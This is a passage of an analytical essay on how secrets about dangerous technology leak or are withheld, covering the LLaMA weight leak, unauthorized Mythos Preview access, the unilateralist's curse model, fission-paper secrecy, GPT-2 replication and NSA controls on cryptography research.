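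Tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but today anyone with modest training can do it with a machine. The same has happened in much of AI, where free software now lets students train small language models with techniques that once required specialists. If AI agents do more of a lab's research, more of its know-how may also end up in code, instructions and logs. A thief could copy those files in an afternoon, and the thief's own AI agents might be able to use them.

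### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers whom it approved case by case. The following month, CyberScoop reported that someone had posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own page for the software. Copies spread quickly through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which Meta could have them removed.

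That June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that the leak had been predictable (Hawley 2023). They asked how many researchers the company had approved, how it had chosen them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on its own servers instead of giving them copies.

The estimate of p depends on the number of recipients. If there were 1,000 and one of them leaked the weights within a week, that would be one leak in about 19 person-years, or about sixty times the Los Alamos rate. A single case chosen because it leaked cannot establish a rate, but a high rate would not be surprising, because the recipients worked for many institutions and Meta had limited means of punishing them. Many people in the field thought that such models should be public, so whoever posted the link could expect more thanks than blame.

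The LLaMA leak showed that one holder's decision can be enough to end secrecy permanently, because nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied. LLaMA itself was not very dangerous, and far better models have since become freely available.

### Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept tighter control of Mythos Preview, a model it announced on April 7, 2026. According to The Next Web, the company withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Selected organizations could use the model for testing through a program called Project Glasswing but did not receive its weights.

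Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They met on Discord, a messaging service, according to Fortune (2026). One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group got in with that person's credentials. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group was not using the model for hacking.

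Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the access went beyond them. Its wording suggests it learned about the group from someone outside the company, after up to two weeks of regular use.

Thousands of people in about 40 companies were authorized to use a model that was supposedly too dangerous to release, according to PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026), a security company's blog post that cites Fortune. David Lindner, the security chief of another company, said that a leak "was bound to happen" at that scale. He also thought that foreign governments almost certainly had access already. The first claim fits the formula, since even a small p adds up over thousands of people. The second goes beyond the evidence, because the group got in with help from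 one of its own members, and a foreign government might not have had such help.

Unlike Meta, Anthropic could cancel an account and examine the records of what the group had done, because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The group would keep only the answers it had already received, although a few answers from a model that finds security flaws could do a lot of harm.

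### Espionage against AI companies

Foreign governments are also trying to learn what AI labs know. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a November Financial Times investigation that mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company that works for the American military. Confirmed thefts of AI secrets for a foreign state are harder to find, and Ding's espionage convictions did not stand.

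A short list of proven cases is weak evidence that spying is rare. The public did not learn about two of the four Los Alamos spies until decades after the war. If someone is passing on a lab's secrets today, its managers may not know.

The companies behave as if the threat is serious. According to Constantin, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and set up enclosed areas inside its offices, with turnstiles and separate access rules for private meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence officers for jobs that involve watching its staff for signs of risk.

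In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors might pressure employees.

The risk from pressure on existing staff depends on how many people hold a secret and how many of them have something a foreign government can threaten, while the risk from false applicants depends on how many people the company hires, because every vacancy is another chance to get in. A company growing as fast as Anthropic has far more openings for a spy to apply to than one of the same size that has stopped growing, and its staff have less time to check each application.

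## The unilateralist's curse when any holder can publish

A secret can also come out because someone thought carefully and concluded that the world would be better off knowing it. If several people hold a secret and each can publish it, the outcome depends on whoever most favors publishing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out how fast this problem grows with the number of people who can act.

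In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defenses, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky. One member disagrees in good faith and mentions the discovery at a conference.

### The model

Suppose that each of N agents can take some action alone, such as publishing a finding. All of them want the common good, so each wants to act only if the action's true value, V, is positive. None of them knows V, but each has an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x.

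If V is negative, publishing would do harm. An agent holds back as long as its estimate is not above zero, which means that its error is no larger than −V. The probability of that is F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V)^N, and the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − F(−V)^N

This is the same formula as for leaks, with 1 − F(−V) as the chance that any one holder will disclose the secret. That chance now depends on how harmful publication would be and how hard the harm is to judge.

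The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, so a V of −1 is a harm about as large as a typical error, and a V of −3 is a harm that most people would recognize.

| Agents able to publish | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 74% |

For V = −1, F(1) is about 0.841, and there is about an even chance that at least one of four agents will publish something they should not. For V = −3, F(3) is about 0.9987, so publication is unlikely with ten agents but likely with a thousand.

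The results depend on the size of the harm relative to the errors. If the errors were twice as large, the chance that at least one of ten agents would publish something with a V of −3 would rise from 1 percent to 50 percent. People probably make larger errors about a new technology than about a familiar one, so a small group that could be trusted with an ordinary chemical formula might publish a harmful finding about an AI model.

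The agent who acts is usually one who has made a large error, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value (the winner's curse). A larger group usually has a better average estimate, because individual errors cancel out, but the average doesn't affect whether anyone publishes. If V is positive, a larger group helps, since someone in it will almost certainly see that publication would do good.

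### Talking, holding back and deferring

Holders can reduce the unilateralist's curse by comparing their evidence before anyone acts, which should bring the most optimistic estimate closer to the others. But they may not know who else has the secret, and explaining the evidence to another lab may disclose the information they are deciding whether to publish.

An agent who can't consult the others can still set a higher threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold, assuming that true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and that every agent knows this and follows the same rule. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, each of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1.

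The figure for two agents takes into account what an agent can infer from being the only one willing to act. On these assumptions, half of any estimate is error on average, so an agent with an estimate of 0.54 should expect a true value of 0.27. But the agent's decision makes a difference only if the other agent holds back, which means that the other estimate was below 0.54. That is evidence against the action, and it lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero.

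If four agents each publish only when they estimate V to be above 1, rather than above 0, the chance that at least one publishes something with a true V of −1 falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. The chance that at least one publishes something with a true V of +1 is still about 94 percent, so they lose little by being careful. But Bostrom and colleagues admit that people can seldom put such numbers on a real decision.

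Agents can also agree to let the group or one member decide. If five agents obey a majority vote, the chance of publishing something with a V of −1 falls from 58 percent to 3 percent. If only one member may decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, the chance is 16 percent, the same as for any single agent, however many people know the secret.

Classification works like the tallest-person rule, except that an official decides instead of the tallest person. Thousands of people with Q clearances may have opinions about whether the public should know some fact about bomb design, but only the Department of Energy has the authority to release it. An official with access to intelligence about foreign weapons programs should judge better than someone chosen for their height. But the rule doesn't correct the official's bias. Officials who expect blame for a harmful release, and none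 for needless secrecy, will probably keep too much secret.

The problem returns between countries. Even if each government has sole control over publication at home, the one that views publication most favorably can still release the information to everyone. American officials recognized this in 1960, when West German centrifuge research was still unclassified. The risk is lower because there are fewer governments than scientists, but four governments are enough for an even chance of a mistake when V is −1.

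Researchers have sometimes deferred to a group without a government telling them to. In mid-1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

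Nuclear physicists had tried something similar before any state employed or cleared them for this work. In 1935 Leo Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. Szilard had also patented his ideas about chain reactions to control how people used them, which made some physicists suspect that he wanted money.

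In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down an unlikely prospect, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

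Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying the same question, and said he might send a cable proposing to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about other matters and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and then argued about whether to publish them. Szilard and Edward Teller opposed publication. Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and accepted the majority's decision. He arranged for the journal to hold the papers, but the group then learned that the French had just published.

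Szilard did not give up, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons that each split released. At the end of March his group cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

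Joliot-Curie replied in early April that his opinion was "to publish now". He and his colleagues disliked secrecy and could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose both credit for their discoveries and funding for research on nuclear power. An inaccurate American news release had also led them to think that the most important facts were already public.

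On April 22 *Nature* printed the French group's estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The real number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists alerted their government, two of them in a joint letter to the War Office. The physicist George Thomson alerted the British government. Both governments began to support uranium research.

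The French decision resembles the curse, since one group published while several others were willing to wait. But the curse describes people acting only for the common good, and the French were also thinking of their own credit and funding. It is also unclear whether V, the value of publishing, was negative. Germany never built a bomb, while British research later helped persuade the Americans that they could build one. Britain might have started without the French paper. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and told colleagues in Britain, and Bostrom et al. credit this disclosure with starting the British bomb project.

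Withholding worked much better the following year. After the war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, Britain and France stopped publishing on fission. American journals kept publishing such work, so Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and persuaded other authors, one at a time, to withhold theirs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request. Later in 1940, German scientists mismeasured carbon's absorption and ruled it out for their reactors. They tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, instead, but never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

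One important result still got out in June 1940, when two Berkeley physicists published the first step in making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to fission. A higher threshold for publishing would not have stopped them, since they didn't know there was a risk.

Protests about that paper helped Gregory Breit's new review committee win acceptance. The Smyth Report (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*) calls the arrangement "purely voluntary". The discoverers of plutonium submitted their findings to the *Physical Review*, which did not print them until 1946 (Bernstein, *Secrets*). That March, the journal's editor, John Tate, forwarded a batch of withheld papers for publication (APS News, 2024).

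The 1940 scheme came close to having a single decider, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office and one committee reviewed the sensitive ones. Joliot-Curie's closest collaborators had fled to England, where physicists were already keeping quiet. The scheme was also soon needed less, because war research absorbed most American physicists and left hardly any papers to review.

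### Three students and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company worried about fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

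OpenAI had described how the model worked, so outsiders with enough computing power could try to build their own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros building a copy of the largest version, using free computing time from Google. He announced that he would release it on July 1 and asked people to convince him he was wrong.

*the hacker learns to trust*, a forum post about the episode, reports that Leahy still intended to release the model after talking to OpenAI staff for an hour. He decided against it after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. He still believed most of his original arguments, but he now expected somebody to eventually build something truly dangerous, and he wanted researchers to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety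 concerns by then. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of deference under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

Leahy gave up less by withholding his copy of GPT-2 than he had first believed. In *Addendum*, he reported that it performed far worse than the original and was probably less dangerous than the small version OpenAI had already released. He still thought it might give others a shortcut to a stronger model. One commenter on the forum post suspected that friendly attention from prominent researchers had influenced him as much as their arguments.

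Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modeling, made the opposite choice and published their copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the model's largest version. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing time. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that withholding the model was pointless because so many people could replicate it. They also thought defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

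Leahy's restraint therefore didn't affect whether the public could get a copy, as the model predicts. But publication apparently did little harm. OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse by the time it released its own largest version a few months later. Solaiman and colleagues also accepted that motivated people could replicate GPT-2 whether or not OpenAI released it.

Bostrom and colleagues treat V as a fixed quantity, but the harm one holder can prevent by staying silent depends on what the others will do. If a rival is about to publish, most of the harm will happen anyway, and waiting only gives the rival the credit. When every holder reasons this way, a secret can come out even though all of them would rather keep it. Joliot-Curie's group reasoned much the same way in 1939.

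The number of people able to publish also grows as computing becomes cheaper. By June 2024, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost around $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Withholding such a model can gain time for defenders but cannot keep it scarce for long.

According to Commey, giving selected defenders early access puts them ahead only if they install their protections before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the general release. In the baseline case, defenders need three months on average to install protections, and adversaries need about a year and three weeks to obtain a substitute. With a four-month window, the defenders would finish first about 65 percent of the time. If adversaries needed only half as long because more labs were close to releasing a similar model, the chance would fall to 58 percent.

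Anthropic used a similar approach with Mythos. It first limited access to selected organizations, then opened a version to the public in June 2026 with some safeguards (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, 2026).

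### Shared errors and mixed motives

The 74 percent figure for a thousand agents applies if their errors are independent. But researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.5, meaning that all agents share half the variance in each error, the figure falls to about 17 percent. For ten agents, it stays at about 1 percent.

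Correlation also makes voting less useful. If a thousand people had independent errors, a majority would almost never approve something with a V of −1. With a correlation of 0.5, a majority would approve it about 8 percent of the time, and adding more voters would not help. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and the French group all wrongly thought a bomb was unlikely to be built soon, so a vote among them would have reached the same conclusion. The French, at least, pictured a bomb that would need tons of ordinary uranium, because nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235.

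A commenter on the forum essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* therefore advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". If researchers form their opinions independently, a vote can draw on more than one source of evidence. A norm that pressures them to agree with one another, as well as to wait for one another before publishing, would make the vote a weaker safeguard.

The model leaves out real agents' selfish motives, but these can be added as a bonus or penalty for publishing. If publication brings an agent credit or money worth one unit on the same scale as V, the chance that at least one of ten agents publishes something with a V of −3 rises from 1 percent to 21 percent. With a thousand agents, a penalty of one unit reduces the chance from 74 percent to 3 percent.

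Szilard and Breit both understood the importance of rewarding physicists who withheld their work. Szilard suggested paying the young ones, and Breit promised authors eventual credit. The Atomic Energy Act later added penalties for disclosing secrets. A commercial lab can both reward researchers for work they never publish and fire them if they publish without permission.

### Whether to count people or labs

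Most employees of AI companies are not free to publish, so N may be the number of labs that hold a secret. Anthropic, for example, made one decision about Mythos as a company, even though many employees may have had opinions. With five labs, the chance that at least one publishes something with a V of −3 is under 1 percent, but the chance is 58 percent if V is −1. Having few deciders therefore offers little protection when the harm is hard to judge.

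However, employees under contract can still publish. One who feels strongly enough can post the secret and accept the consequences, and if the motive is the common good, this is an instance of the unilateralist's curse rather than theft or carelessness. Employees are therefore better treated as agents who can publish but face a penalty for doing so.

Suppose that five labs and 1,000 of their employees know something with a V of −2. The labs face no penalty for publishing, while the employees count being fired and sued as a penalty of two units. If errors are independent, there is an 11 percent chance that at least one lab publishes and a 3 percent chance that at least one employee does. But if the employees count the penalty as only one unit, perhaps because another lab would hire them at once, the chance that at least one of them publishes rises to 74 percent.

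The size of a workforce can matter even when its members are not free to publish. Size has almost no effect if the penalty for publishing is strong enough, but it becomes the main factor if the penalty is somewhat weaker. The risk of losing a clearance was a heavy penalty for a bomb designer, who had nowhere else to work, while the same contract can deter one AI researcher much more than another. This jump in the effect of size would be smaller if researchers shared the same errors, as it is in the simpler cases.

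### When the lone publisher is right

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that people in this situation should usually conform, acting alone less often than their own judgment suggests. They also give a counterexample, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Most of the people cleared to read the papers presumably thought he should not leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet.

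One possible answer is to include outsiders in the imagined vote, since many of them would have favored the leak. That works well enough in Ellsberg's case, because outsiders could have had an opinion about whether the government should hide its failures in Vietnam, but less well for a technical secret, which outsiders may not be able to judge without learning it.

The people who could have leaked the papers may also have had reasons other than the common good to keep them secret. A commenter on the forum essay pointed out that most of these people had taken part in what the papers revealed. Deferring to a group makes sense if its members are honestly trying to answer the same question. An employee with evidence of a company's misconduct has much less reason to defer to colleagues who took part in it.

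The essay argues that unilateral action has mostly been good for the world, citing Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It adds that loyalty, punishment and the desire to fit in already discourage people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history on balance. But they suspect that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. They also think that modern science, which awards prizes for originality, restrains people less than the Church once did.

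*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* allows for caution about weapons technology but argues that its dangers are widely understood, so well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor. The history of fission is evidence against this. In 1939 leading nuclear physicists disagreed about whether fission was dangerous, and some of those who wanted to publish had fled fascism. Howard Morland also thought he was serving the public when he described the hydrogen bomb.

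In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the model but asks where it matters in practice. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria, and a computer program predicts possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even if competitors would not, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. Many institutions make good use of overoptimistic individuals in this way. Armstrong expects the curse to be most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and expects future AI to combine all three.

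The best guide may therefore be whether anyone can correct a mistake after publication. If a lab publishes a disappointing training method, others will try it and discard it. No one can take back copied model weights or working instructions for making a pathogen. Ellsberg's documents could damage a government's reputation, but a reader could not have used them to start an epidemic. Deference is easiest to justify for technical findings that many people could misuse, and hardest to justify for evidence of wrongdoing by the people asking for silence.

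### When any reviewer can block publication

The same arithmetic works in reverse when all N reviewers must approve a paper, because a single pessimist can stop it. A paper with a positive V passes with probability F(V)^N. If V is +1, four reviewers will block it 50 percent of the time and ten will block it 82 percent, even though they all want the common good. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

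A lab creates the same problem if it sends a safety paper to a lawyer, a security officer, a press officer and an executive, and lets each of them stop it. Adding a fifth reviewer to guard against leaks would also block more papers that deserve to come out. Governments can obstruct one another in the same way, as Britain did with the Smyth Report.

Publishing too little is especially harmful when the information would make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a flipside of the curse. If a single state finds out how to handle the alignment problem (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and shares the answer, other states are likely to adopt it. A treaty that required every state to approve such a disclosure would remove that advantage.

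Vetoes within labs and competition between them can partly cancel out. Suppose that five labs make the same discovery and that each has four reviewers with a veto. If V is +1, each lab has about a 50 percent chance of publishing, and the chance that at least one does is 97 percent. If V is −1, publication requires all four reviewers at some lab to be wrong at once, which has about a 0.3 percent chance. These figures assume that the twenty reviewers' errors are unrelated, but colleagues at one company are likely to make similar mistakes. The figures also assume that five labs have the discovery, and if only one does, its four reviewers can keep it from everyone.

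## Clearances for civilian researchers: the case of cryptography

In 1981 American cryptographers tried a form of review in which the National Security Agency could read a paper before publication and object to it, but the author was free to publish it anyway.

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is the closest test of whether a state can impose secrecy on researchers it does not employ. Governments treated the subject as their own for decades before universities and companies took it up. It is also a harder test than bomb design, because someone with a method of breaking a code may need only a computer and an intercepted message to use it, while a bomb design still requires plutonium.

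### Secret discoveries that outsiders repeated

In 1970 James Ellis, of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, realized that two people might be able to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973. GCHQ kept both results secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. It became known as RSA, after their initials, and much of the internet came to depend on it.

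Cleared government employees kept the earlier work secret for 27 years, with no known leak, until GCHQ acknowledged it in 1997. But outsiders had the practical method after four years.

IBM, a private company, kept a secret of this kind for longer. In 1974 its researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis while designing the cipher that became the American government's Data Encryption Standard. The technique attacks a cipher by tracking how small changes in the input affect the output. After discussions with the NSA, IBM agreed not to publish it. Eli Biham and Shamir, by then working in Israel, published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about it since 1974.

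IBM's secret lasted sixteen years, though no law required the company to keep it. Very few people outside government were studying ciphers in 1974, so others were slow to rediscover what IBM had found.

### The secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai

The Stanford and MIT papers alarmed some people at the NSA. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was sponsoring a conference at Cornell University. He warned that discussing cryptography there might violate arms export rules. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied prompting the letter.

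Stanford's lawyers told Hellman that the university would defend him if the government prosecuted, but could not promise the same for his students. So although the letter had no legal force, Hellman presented two papers that his students had planned to give at the conference, while the students stood beside him.

The following April, the government used its legal power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order inventors to keep a patent application secret if publication might harm national security, even if they have never worked for the government. An inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government had already used patent secrecy against Keith Brueckner's laser fusion work.

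One of the orders went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Davida had a grant from the National Science Foundation and no security clearance. The other went to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who, with three partners, had designed a cheap voice scrambler called the Phasorphone. They hoped to sell it to users of telephones and citizens band radios.

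Both recipients complained publicly. Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested on his behalf. The government lifted the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against Nicolai in October. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, later described the order against Davida as a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in the open literature.

The orders worked badly because Davida and Nicolai, unlike the centrifuge companies, had little reason to cooperate. Davida's career depended on publishing, and his university was willing to defend him. Nicolai could not sell his product if he obeyed.

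### Inman's warnings and the voluntary review of papers

Inman then tried persuasion, which was unusual for the head of an agency that rarely spoke in public. In a 1978 interview with *Science*, he called for a dialogue with academics. He also raised the idea of giving the NSA the kind of authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over nuclear research, which could have made new ciphers born secret. In a January 1979 speech, he warned that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages from American code-breakers and find weaknesses in American codes.

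The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Baum was one of its chairmen, and its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them, and the agency would quickly identify anything it wanted changed or left out. If the author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee could give its opinion, but the author would still decide.

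Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that open research did any damage and that restraints would weaken the protection of civilian computer systems, which also needed good cryptography.

Inman continued to press scientists to cooperate. In January 1982, by then deputy director of the CIA, he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists might face much harsher laws if they did not accept some review. Congress never passed such a law for cryptography.

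Nobody can calculate what share of researchers complied, because the NSA could count only the papers it received. It apparently received a couple of hundred during the 1980s and objected to a handful. Some of the field's leading researchers took part, although several sent their papers to the NSA and to colleagues at the same time. The agency could still comment on these papers, but more people were already getting copies while its staff read them.

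Researchers also had reason to distrust the NSA. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of a research proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared it would give the agency control over publication. The foundation eventually paid for the work itself. A funder can attach secrecy to a grant only if the researcher has no other source of funding.

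A later case shows why the review was losing its purpose. In January 1987 the Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on a method for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. Shamir and two colleagues at Israel's Weizmann Institute had invented it. They were not Americans, had done the work in Israel and had already described it at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days, reportedly with the NSA's help.

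Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman at Cornell, was working for Xerox in 1989 when the company showed the NSA his design for two new ciphers. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and both Xerox and Merkle deferred. But Merkle had already sent his paper to academic reviewers. One of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who had no obligation to Merkle or Xerox and posted it on the internet. If Gilmore was wrong about the risk, this would be an example of the unilateralist's curse, though no harm from the paper has come to light.

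The NSA review lapsed without a formal end. Researchers faced no penalty for ignoring it and got no reward for taking part, unlike under Gregory Breit's scheme for fission papers. The field grew and became more international, so a foreign researcher might publish first while an American waited for the NSA. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on fundamental research, gave universities another reason to expect that unclassified work would stay free of controls.

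### Export controls on encryption in the 1990s

The government had more control over products than over papers. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department license to export it. Officials readily approved mass-market software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. American customers could have 128-bit keys, which are far harder to guess because each additional bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try.

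In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies spread abroad over the internet almost at once. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a book. The rules did not restrict the export of books, so a foreigner could legally buy a copy and scan the code into a computer.

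Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need a license. He sued in 1995, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A federal appeals court agreed with him in May 1999, by two votes to one. The majority held that the export rules were a prior restraint because they let officials refuse a license with few limits on their discretion and no prompt court review.

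The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew it later that year to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then loosened its export rules, and the lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final decision on whether they were constitutional. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide that question either. A clearance requirement for private research would therefore face a serious constitutional objection, but courts might still uphold it.

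The export controls also failed in the market. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers at his workplace and nearby universities. Customers who knew this had good reason to buy products with stronger encryption. A 1999 survey led by Lance Hoffman of George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most strong encryption after a one-time technical review.

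Some of the damage lasted much longer than the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that American companies had once built in for foreign customers. An attacker could trick a modern browser into using them, so a rule meant to keep foreign communications readable had also made Americans less secure.

### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found

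AI companies were openly publishing attacks on cryptography as recently as July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two found with Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them without helping attackers.

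The timing seemed fortunate because governments and companies were replacing older encryption with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, and were still choosing among new schemes. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI could increase confidence in the replacements by attacking them in public, unless it undermined all the hard mathematical problems on which cryptography relies.

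The next findings did affect systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

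The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They have also restricted access to the findings and are making it harder for people to use their models, including internal ones, to develop attacks on common encryption.

This secrecy differs from the kind that protects a bomb design. The public can do nothing useful with a warning that a new bomb needs less plutonium, but people who rely on weak encryption can replace it. They need to know that a weakness exists, even if they should not learn how to exploit it. The companies announced the remedy but withheld the attack method. Once everyone has switched, the method will be useful to an attacker mainly for reading old messages that somebody has intercepted and stored.

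### The reported pause and the proposed clearances

The joint statement does not mention a pause in research, which is known mainly from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. According to Constantin, The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from the mathematics of breaking encryption, and days later The New York Times traced pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA. The Times also reported that the agency wanted any future research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

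On December 6, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, citing two people familiar with the matter. The report, reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November. One of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

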